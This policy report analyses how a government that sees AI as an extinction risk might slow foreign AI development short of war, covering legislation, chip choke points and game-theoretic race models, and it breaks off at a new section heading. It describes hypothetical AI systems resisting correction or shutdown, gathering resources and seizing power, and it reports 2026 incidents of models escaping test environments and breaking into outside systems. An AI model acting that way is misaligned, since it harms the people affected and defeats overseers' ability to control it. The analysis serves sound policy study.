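# How a government that sees AI as an extinction risk could restrain foreign AI development without military force

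## The extinction claim, what AI development depends on, and what counts as non-military

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task. Some of the researchers working on these systems and a growing number of legislators believe that such a system could kill everyone on Earth, whichever country builds it. A government that shared this belief could stop its own companies, but companies abroad would still pose the danger, so it would have a reason to slow or stop AI development in other countries too. In this report, the restraining state is such a government, and the target state is the country whose AI development it wants to slow or stop. Short of war, the restraining state can negotiate, cut off supplies, spy and sabotage. Its choice among these depends first on exactly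 what it fears.

### The argument for extinction

The argument is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. People who expect it soon point out that companies already use AI to speed up AI research. They argue that once AI systems can do most of this research, human experts will no longer limit the pace of progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across a wide range of tasks, might then lead quickly to superintelligence.

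Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in situations unlike its training. If it ends up pursuing something slightly different from what they wanted, being corrected or switched off would get in the way of its goal. A capable enough system would resist both, and it would gather money and computers because they help with almost any goal. People notice and fix this when the system is weak, but with a superintelligence they might fail on the first try and get no second one. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. People would die even if the system bore them no malice, because a system that takes over land, energy and industry for its own ends leaves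 them nothing to live on.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes several versions of the story. In some, a single system cooperates until it is strong enough to seize power. In others, societies gradually hand over control as AI replaces people in business and government. Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's four authors, founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper is therefore not neutral, but its account of the disagreement is useful.

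The argument applies regardless of the builder's nationality or intentions. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes, "If any country develops superintelligence, every nation and every citizen is under threat." A country's caution does little to protect it if a less careful country builds superintelligence first. By the same reasoning, a state that restrains foreign AI development is in as much danger from its own laboratories as from foreign ones.

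Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. In July, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the American company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Its competitor Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected to the internet. These incidents are good evidence that developers can fail to contain what they build, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want, which is the step the argument depends on most.

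### How likely, and according to whom

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping its models in line with what people want, puts it above 10 percent within the next decade, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has dismissed the fear as preposterous.

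The people who get quoted are a poor sample of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. All these numbers are judgments that can't be checked against past cases, and people answer over different time spans and sometimes about different outcomes. The spread still matters for policy, because a government might accept a serious quarrel with a nuclear-armed rival to remove a 20 percent chance of extinction but not a one in ten thousand chance.

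Many people who reject the premise still see risks in AI. Amadori and his co-authors call their view the "replacement doctrine". It holds that AI will take over a large share of human work, with risks of unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation, but will neither end civilisation nor give one country military supremacy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that economies take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology, whatever laboratories achieve, which leaves time for ordinary safeguards such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may do. They also warn that trying to stop the technology from spreading would concentrate power and make societies more fragile. If they are right, a state that restrained foreign AI development would do real damage without improving safety.

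Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, makes a different complaint. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that politicians are losing control over the companies and that the technology itself is not the problem. He argues that a world treaty would take years, while prosecutors could use existing laws against executives now.

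Much of this dispute is about whether control of AI will first fail in small ways that people can repair before a large failure arrives. The escapes of 2026 fit either view. A sceptic can count them as small failures that were caught and corrected, while someone who accepts the extinction argument will answer that a more capable system would have hidden better. The rapid gains of the past two years have weakened forecasts that AI itself would improve slowly, but the separate claim that economies adopt it slowly may still hold.

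### Losing control, or losing to a rival

A second fear, which Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", often accompanies the first. Its adherents expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist it. They expect AI that does AI research to widen any lead, since the better system also improves faster. The leader would then use its systems for weapons, cyberattacks and mass production until it could easily disarm everyone else. President Donald Trump expressed the idea at the United Nations in September 2026: "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quoted him the same week that two members of Congress proposed banning superintelligence.

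Both camps expect superintelligence soon and think it will be overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree about whether the people who build it can control it, and almost every policy choice depends on the answer. A government that fears domination by a rival builds faster at home, welcomes progress among its allies, and is satisfied once the rival is far enough behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and his co-authors quote at length, would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

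A lead over rivals is not enough for a government that fears loss of control, because a rival two years behind is still on course to build the same dangerous system two years later. Allied laboratories and the government's own are also threats. But this government can offer to stop its own development in exchange for others stopping theirs, which a government bent on winning cannot.

The two fears can lead to the same act, such as denying a rival advanced chips, and the target state sees only the denial. The restraining state's actions at home are a better guide to its motive. Politicians also hold both fears at once. Greg Casar, a sponsor of the American ban, has warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

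### Where governments and legislatures stood in December 2026

The campaign for a ban took its present form in October 2025, with a short public statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI. People who agree on little else also signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

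In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. The government declined, and backbench bills rarely become law without government support. In November 2025 the government had told Parliament that superintelligence was uncertain but that its possibility "must be taken seriously", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower national security measures.

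ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* addresses what a country should do about superintelligence built elsewhere. Developers in Britain could face up to life imprisonment under the bill, but it creates no offence for work carried out wholly abroad. For the rest of the world it relies on a treaty, which the home secretary would have to seek. The treaty should allow its members to take "measures to induce the accession of non-parties", which could mean anything from aid to sanctions. The bill also requires plans for the case in which someone, "within or outside the United Kingdom", seems likely to build a superintelligence. Those plans must coordinate the armed forces and the intelligence services, but the bill does not specify what the services would then do.

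The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced on 23 and 24 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version draws the line for the pause at systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level the largest models reached around 2023. The sponsors' wording has moved. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would have caught AGI too; the version at introduction speaks of AI that exceeds them. Both versions commit the United States to pursue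 agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, so that nobody develops superintelligence "anywhere in the world". (An export control is a law that forbids or licenses the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers.)

Sanders had already written a more specific export rule into his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from March. It would bar the sale of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those he wants at home. The bill is only partly motivated by extinction. Its findings cite Hinton's estimate, but few countries would qualify to buy the hardware, because their laws would also have to share AI's profits with workers, protect electricity customers and create union jobs.

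None of these American bills has passed. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and at least one of the bill's backers wants it at the top of the new agenda. But bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump also treats AI as a race with China.

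At the United Nations, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. The appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for mandatory testing before release. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.) It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses set capability thresholds. The word "extinction" does not appear in it. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, and that President Alexander Stubb of Finland said he and his Norwegian co-organiser did not take a doom-laden view. They were worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI and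 autonomous weapons. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not join the appeal. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that in the same week Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

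As far as the public record shows, no government has cited extinction risk as its reason for restraining another country's AI industry. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but on military and national security grounds. The two governments also discussed AI in 2026, but neither adopted the extinction argument as policy. The governments whose concerns come closest to that argument have asked for oversight, and the legislators who accept it outright do not yet control a government.

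### What frontier AI depends on

A restraining state can only withhold what it or its friends control. The inputs to frontier AI differ greatly in this respect.

| Input | Who controls it | Can outsiders cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of them; TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced. Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC lead China's own effort | Largely, for new advanced chips; chips already delivered stay in use |
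| Chipmaking tools | ASML in the Netherlands alone sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits; American and Japanese companies supply much of the rest | Yes, if the Dutch, Japanese and American governments act together |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in advanced AI chips | Largely, though Chinese makers are trying to catch up |
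| Data centres | American cloud companies own the largest share; Chinese companies run big fleets of their own; operators in other countries rent to both | Rented capacity abroad, yes; sites inside the target state, no |
| Electricity | Utilities and regulators in the host country | Hardly |
| Researchers | Themselves and their employers, chiefly in the United States and China | At the margin, through visas and job offers |
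| Algorithms | Nobody, once someone has published them; otherwise the company that found them | Only while they stay secret |
| Model weights | The developer, until it releases them or a thief copies them | Not after release |
| Capital | American technology companies and investors, Chinese companies and the Chinese state, Gulf sovereign funds | In part; a determined government can replace foreign money |

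Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Whoever has them can run the model, and some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The first three rows contain the choke points, stages of a supply chain where so few suppliers operate that they can cut others off. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, so they are easier to restrict than ideas, which can cross borders in a research paper. Policy proposals therefore often focus on compute, the processing power that AI companies use to train and run their systems. ControlAI's draft requires the British government to monitor compute and leaves other resources to the minister's discretion, and Miotti counts on "the leverage the West already holds" over chips.

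Several governments share that leverage. The United States cannot cut off the supply of chipmaking tools for long without the Dutch and the Japanese, and a British or Canadian government acting alone could cut off almost none of the inputs. The relative importance of the inputs may also change. As AI systems take over AI research, a country short of human experts can use compute in their place, which would make chips matter more and visa policy less. Better algorithms tend to make chips matter less, since they get more capability out of each one.

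### Which measures count as non-military

Here, a measure is non-military if the restraining state neither uses nor threatens armed force against the target state's people, territory or property. The mildest such measures are sharing evidence of danger, offering technical help with safety and negotiating limits that bind both sides. A government can also offer aid or access to technology in exchange for restraint, or apply economic pressure through export controls, sanctions, investment bans or the exclusion of foreign AI products from its market. Covertly, it can spy on a laboratory, secretly lure away its staff or tamper with equipment being shipped to it. Espionage breaks the target state's laws, but states have long practised it on one another without treating it as war.

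Cyber sabotage is a borderline case of non-military action. An intruder who secretly corrupts a training run could set a company back by months without hurting anyone, but one who sets fire to a data centre's power equipment may kill workers. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, and many governments judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so one that does as much damage as a bomb can count as force. Military units also carry out many cyber operations. Sabotage that delays or degrades a project without physical destruction therefore only just counts as non-military, and sabotage that predictably injures people does not count.

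Open strikes on data centres, which some writers have proposed as a last resort, are clearly military, and so is a naval blockade of chip shipments. Threats are harder to classify. Miotti wants agreements on superintelligence "backed by credible deterrence" but does not specify the deterrent. His proposal is non-military if the deterrent is the loss of chip supplies, but a government that lets the target state believe it would launch missiles has adopted a military approach, even if it never launches any.

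## Deciding whether restraining a rival would lower the risk

A pause at home leaves foreign laboratories free to build a superintelligence, so a government that fears extinction must also decide what to do about them. Suppose it gets good evidence that a rival will probably be able to build one within two years. Some writers call this the rival AI deployment problem. The government can let the rival go ahead, seek an agreement before the rival builds the system or uses it, or coerce the rival by making threats and setting back its work.

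### Acquiesce, agree or coerce

Acquiescence does not provoke a war, and powerful states have chosen it before. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb or, a few years later, the hydrogen bomb. Most countries have no other choice, because they have little to bargain or threaten with. A government that acquiesces can still prepare for its rival's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States neither race to AGI nor try to slow it, but make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces. These measures would help against a rival with better weapons but much less against an AI that kills everyone, so acquiescence suits a government that thinks extinction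 unlikely or expects every attempt at restraint to fail.

An agreement could remove the danger without conflict, and it could bind the restraining state's own laboratories too. It would probably have to ban the use of any advanced system until its builders can show that it does what they intend. It would also have to limit what the system may be used for, because a rival would fear even a perfectly obedient superintelligence in foreign hands. Each side must also be able to check that the other is complying, which is difficult. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr still prefers this approach and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

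The main attraction of coercion is that a state can start it alone. Sanctions by the United States and its allies helped bring about the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges. The sanctions and the worm delayed the programme without ending it.

Whichever option it picks, the government needs to know how close the rival is to superintelligence. The speed of the Soviet atomic programme surprised the United States, and in the late 1950s American analysts believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than missiles. Tests of what a system can do are also often inaccurate. A government that mistakes an ordinary AI industry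 for a bid for superintelligence may coerce a state that was not racing and give it a reason to start.

A rival that also feared extinction from AI might stop developing it without being coerced. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a rival would do so.

### When fear is enough to stop a race

According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a pause can serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so they have a stake in that conclusion. But their model is simple enough to check. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. Four quantities decide what is best for them:

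- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. At 0 the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states whoever built the system. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
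- Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence and whether anyone can. The higher it is, the less reliably a lead turns into victory.

In the model, a state that gets there first causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. The 15 percent is a judgment that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, though no survey yields it directly. Racing against a paused rival also adds 0.15 to a state's capability. Because the same number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained, the model cannot represent a case where racing is very dangerous but only slightly faster.

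When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Write Q for the rival's chance of winning in that situation, and B for 0.15/σ. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too once

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1.

If the rival races, the state does best to pause once

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

Both thresholds rise with Q, because a state that expects to lose has more to gain from speeding up. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these values:

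| State | Pauses if the rival pauses, once C reaches | Pauses even if the rival races, once C reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, 0.2 ahead | any value | 1.35 |
| Laggard, 0.2 behind | 3.56 | 16.4 |
| Either state, level | 1.59 | 8.86 |

When W is 1, a safe loss is worth zero, so a C of 3.56 means that the gap between a safe loss and catastrophe is 3.56 times the gap between victory and a safe loss.

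Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes. When two states are level, both race if C is below 1.59 (Preemption). If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so the result depends on their confidence in each other (Trust). Above 8.86, both pause whatever they expect (Safe Harmony). The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and C between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

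In the model, a state gains by racing only for some values of C, although critics of a moratorium often say that it always gains. Whether real governments have crossed the thresholds is a separate question. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising. They also cite Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain between 2023 and 2025, and none of it is good evidence of how China's leaders see the danger.

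### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

A restraining state most needs to understand subversion, in which the leader is frightened enough to pause and the laggard sees the pause as its chance to win. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard's probability of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses. Since 15 percent of its wins end in catastrophe, the overall risk is 5.7 percent. If both raced, the risk would be 15 percent whoever won. A pause at home therefore lowers the risk in this model even when the rival ignores it, because the careful leader will probably still finish first.

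If the leader uses export controls or other pressure to double its lead to 0.4, the laggard becomes slightly less willing to pause. Its threshold rises from 3.56 to 4.09, because a state that will almost certainly lose by playing safe gives up little by taking risks. But the laggard now wins only 8 percent of the time, and the overall risk falls to 1.1 percent. This reduction depends on the leader using its longer lead to act cautiously. If it keeps racing at home, the risk stays at 15 percent, because the two states are equally careless and the pressure changes only their odds of winning.

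In the model, pausing means building superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety, so a paused leader can still win. This assumption favors pausing, because a government that never built superintelligence would eventually lose to a rival that kept going, and the 15 percent risk would return. The game also ends as soon as somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system, which would restore much of the risk unless the winner stopped it.

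Unlike pressure, which limits what the laggard can do, persuasion and bargaining aim to change what it wants. If the leader could convincingly promise to share the benefits, so that W fell from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold would drop from 3.56 to 2.19. Greater doubt also lowers the threshold, to 1.57 when σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, because sprinting then leads to victory less reliably.

The model gives both states the same value of C, which is one of its acknowledged limits. A state trying to restrain a rival usually faces one whose value differs from its own. If different values go into the formulas, Subversion results whenever the leader's C is above 1.35 and the laggard's is below 3.56, however far above 1.35 the leader's is. A frightened laggard is in a worse position. Even with C at 10, its best response to a racing leader is to race, so its fear gives it a reason to seek a deal but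 not to stop alone.

### Why other models give other answers

People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing is self-defeating. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack before the superintelligence is built. A technology that quickly surpasses every military also leaves little time to learn how to control it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

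Each state would then rather hold back, provided the other does too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other 0. (Their printed table appears to swap these last two scores, but the text is clear.) With these scores, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that the other will, which is why they think inspection need not be perfect. That threshold depends heavily on the score for mutual restraint. If it were 3 instead of 10, the state would need to see at least a one in two chance that the other will hold back.

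Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would build superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, it will build. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this government has set C to zero. It may make this choice even if it fully understands the extinction argument.

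*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND publication, models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Getting AGI first is worth A, and getting it second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. When c is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. When c is above 2, mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable once reached.

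In this model, a country achieves nothing by holding back alone, because both countries bear the full c once either one accelerates. Roussel and colleagues let the risk depend on who wins, so in their model the leader can do some good by acting alone. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends largely on whether a careful winner could protect the world from a careless runner-up.

Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off, because the ordinary profits of steady development count for more. Suppose racing has a net attraction of 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, steady development needs to earn only 0.11 more per round to offset that attraction. At 50 percent, it needs to earn 1 more. It will therefore be hard to keep governments that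 expect AGI soon to a slow pace.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. The race in this model is already under way, and each state assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy. A state would lose the same amount from global ruin whether it led or followed, so that loss cancels out when it compares the two options, and a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter it. Tan adds what he calls a saviour premium. If a state gives its own system a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 percent, going first is worth an extra tenth of the loss from ruin. The more a state fears ruin and the less it trusts its rival, the stronger its reason to hurry.

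In Tan's model, states can only deploy or wait. A state that could also stop its rival from deploying would avoid the 20 percent risk from the rival's AI without taking the 10 percent risk of deploying its own. If restraint works, the fear that drives a state to race is an even better reason to restrain its rival.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated. When they play it once, however, sabotage is the best policy for each, so each sabotages the other. Repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce all make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only once the model includes existential and other shared dangers that build up over time. On Root's account, a state that hinders its rival should at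 least expect the rival to hinder it in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more hopeful and think threats of sabotage could deter bids for dominance, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

None of these authors measured what governments believe, and they disagree mostly because they start from different assumptions. Katzke and Futerman's account fits best if the rival has not committed itself to superintelligence and could come to share the fear of extinction. In that case, early coercion could ruin an achievable agreement. Tan's account fits if the rival is already racing to build superintelligence and considers losing as bad as dying, in which case it will stop only when it can no longer continue.

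### How much added risk of war a policy can bear

A government that tries to force restraint on a rival also has to count the added chance of war. Suppose restraint would cut the probability of extinction from 15 to 12 percent, a fall of 0.03. If a war would be a tenth as bad as extinction, the policy breaks even when it raises the chance of war by 30 percentage points, because 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If a war would be half as bad, the policy breaks even at 6 points. In general, the tolerable increase in the chance of war is the fall in extinction risk divided by the harm of war as a fraction of the harm of extinction.

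The 15 percent is the assumption that Roussel and colleagues make, and the other numbers are inventions for the sake of the example. Their use is to show what the answer is sensitive to:

| Effect of the policy on extinction risk | Tolerable added chance of war, if war costs 0.1 | If war costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 15% to 12% | 30 points | 6 points |
| Equally likely to end at 12% or 16% | 10 points | 2 points |
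| Falls from 1.5% to 1.2%, because the danger was smaller than feared | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| Rises from 15% to 16%, because the rival hurries | none | none |

In the last row, the policy fails even if it carries no risk of war. A rival under pressure may skip tests, move its work to secret sites or pour state money into a crash programme, and the policy is not justified if this adds more danger than the delay removes. The government will not know in advance how the rival will react. If success would cut the risk from 15 percent to 12 and failure would raise it to 16, the pressure needs at least a one in four chance of success to avoid raising the expected risk.

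How much harm a war would do, as a fraction of the harm of extinction, is partly an ethical judgment. If only people now alive count, a value of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 800 million deaths. Someone who also counts all future generations will give a war with many survivors a far smaller value. Below 0.03, the policy in the first row comes out as worthwhile even if it is certain to cause a war. A government should distrust that result, because it depends entirely on an estimated three-percentage-point fall in risk that nobody can check.

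Restraint causes other harms, such as lost trade and delayed medicines. If these come to 0.01, the tolerable figures in the first row drop to 20 and 4 points. The government should also compare coercion with its best alternative. If a treaty would bring the risk down to the same 12 percent without adding any danger of war, coercion would offer no further benefit.

### Whether the delay buys any safety

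Delay can lower the risk from 15 to 12 percent only if, in the meantime, people learn how to control the system or decide not to build it. Otherwise, a system that would kill everyone in 2028 would do the same in 2030.

Tan assumes that research makes deployment safer by removing the same proportion of the remaining risk each year, which makes it easy to calculate how long a delay must last. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, getting from 15 to 12 percent takes a little over two years. If it removes only a fiftieth, the same reduction takes eleven years. Export controls that set a rival back by two years could lower the risk considerably in the first case but only slightly in the second. The delay must also hold for every developer close to the goal, including those in the restraining state, and the developers must use what the safety researchers find.

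*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that slower progress in capabilities gives safety research more time, and that racing lowers the chance of solving the safety problem. This is plausible if safety work can continue during the pause, but less so if researchers learn mainly by studying the most capable systems, since stopping work on those systems would slow safety research too. Pressure can also damage the research directly, because a target state that hides its laboratories will be reluctant to report accidents or let its scientists share findings with foreigners.

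Good safety research does not end a race by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines "pacing the frontier", a proposal that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in September 2026 to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety can catch up. The paper models profit-seeking firms rather than states. It assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, and that the risk of disaster grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the fastest possible development, it can remain an equilibrium for all the firms to race, because each expects the others to keep racing. A government that delays a race therefore also needs a plan for when the delay ends, or the same rivals will start again where they left off.

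### What the rival sees

A government that denies a rival chips while its own companies build larger systems looks like a competitor, even if it wants to prevent extinction. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, the rival should hold back only if it sees at least a one in nine chance that the other side will too. A government that is visibly racing pushes the rival's estimate of that chance towards zero, so the rival's best response is to race, even if it also fears superintelligence.

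American statements make it easy to see efforts to restrain a rival as attempts to get ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". President Trump talks about AI in similar terms. Rendall and colleagues fear a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety at home and through cooperation while avoiding anything that would provoke such a race.

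If they are right about China, heavy pressure could create the race it is supposed to stop. Their reading is open to dispute. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's roadmap is not a national programme, and a government that confuses the two could treat all Chinese AI development as a bid for superintelligence.

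Stopping its own AI development is the clearest way for the restraining state to show what it fears. But if the rival is closer than it appeared, or is lying, the pause gives the rival an opening, as in Subversion. The restraining state can reduce that risk by pausing in stages or by making each further step conditional on the rival's conduct, but it must give something up for its restraint to be convincing.

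### If the belief is wrong

The restraining state might be right that its rival underestimates the danger, or it might be overestimating the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a country that would break a ban has misread the odds. Its leaders might imagine a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. At those odds, the gamble is worth taking unless extinction is more than 19 times as bad as the prize is good. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true odds are far worse and that no government that understood them would race. They also accept that signatories might have to use military force against a country that pressed ahead.

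Their argument explains why persuasion matters so much, but it will persuade only governments that come to share their estimate of the risk. Most researchers who have given a numerical estimate put the risk well below near-certainty. A leader can believe there is a 5 percent risk and still decide to take it, particularly if they expect a rival to take it if they don't.

The other big assumption behind the race is that the winner takes nearly everything, which Jackson (2026) doubts in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects the benefits of advanced AI to accumulate over years and accidents and disruption to reduce them, so a country that adopts the technology later but manages its risks better could overtake the first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the first to arrive would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, W is well below 1 and states have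 less reason to race. Those that fear domination would also have less reason to coerce anyone. The case for coercion based on extinction would remain, because extinction would leave no country able to catch up.

Some scholars who take AGI seriously would still reject restraint. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If she is right, a government that slowed a rival would give up some safety from war as well as the benefits of the technology.

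Doing nothing about a real danger may let everyone die, while coercing a nuclear-armed rival over an imaginary one may start a needless war. The possibility of extinction is a better argument for starting with steps that would do little harm if the danger proved imaginary than for treating the question as settled, as people who accept the extinction argument often do. A government can lift a licence requirement or end a pause when new evidence reassures it, but it cannot undo a war and may find it nearly as hard to talk a rival out of a crash programme that its pressure set off.

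## Choosing what to demand and checking whether it is met

A government restraining a rival must tell it what to stop doing. The rival could meet a very modest demand and still build a superintelligence, but it would probably refuse a very harsh one, because giving in would be worse for it than holding out. The government must also be able to check whether the rival has complied. Otherwise it may keep up the pressure after the rival complies, or lift it when the rival has only promised to comply.

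### Four possible demands

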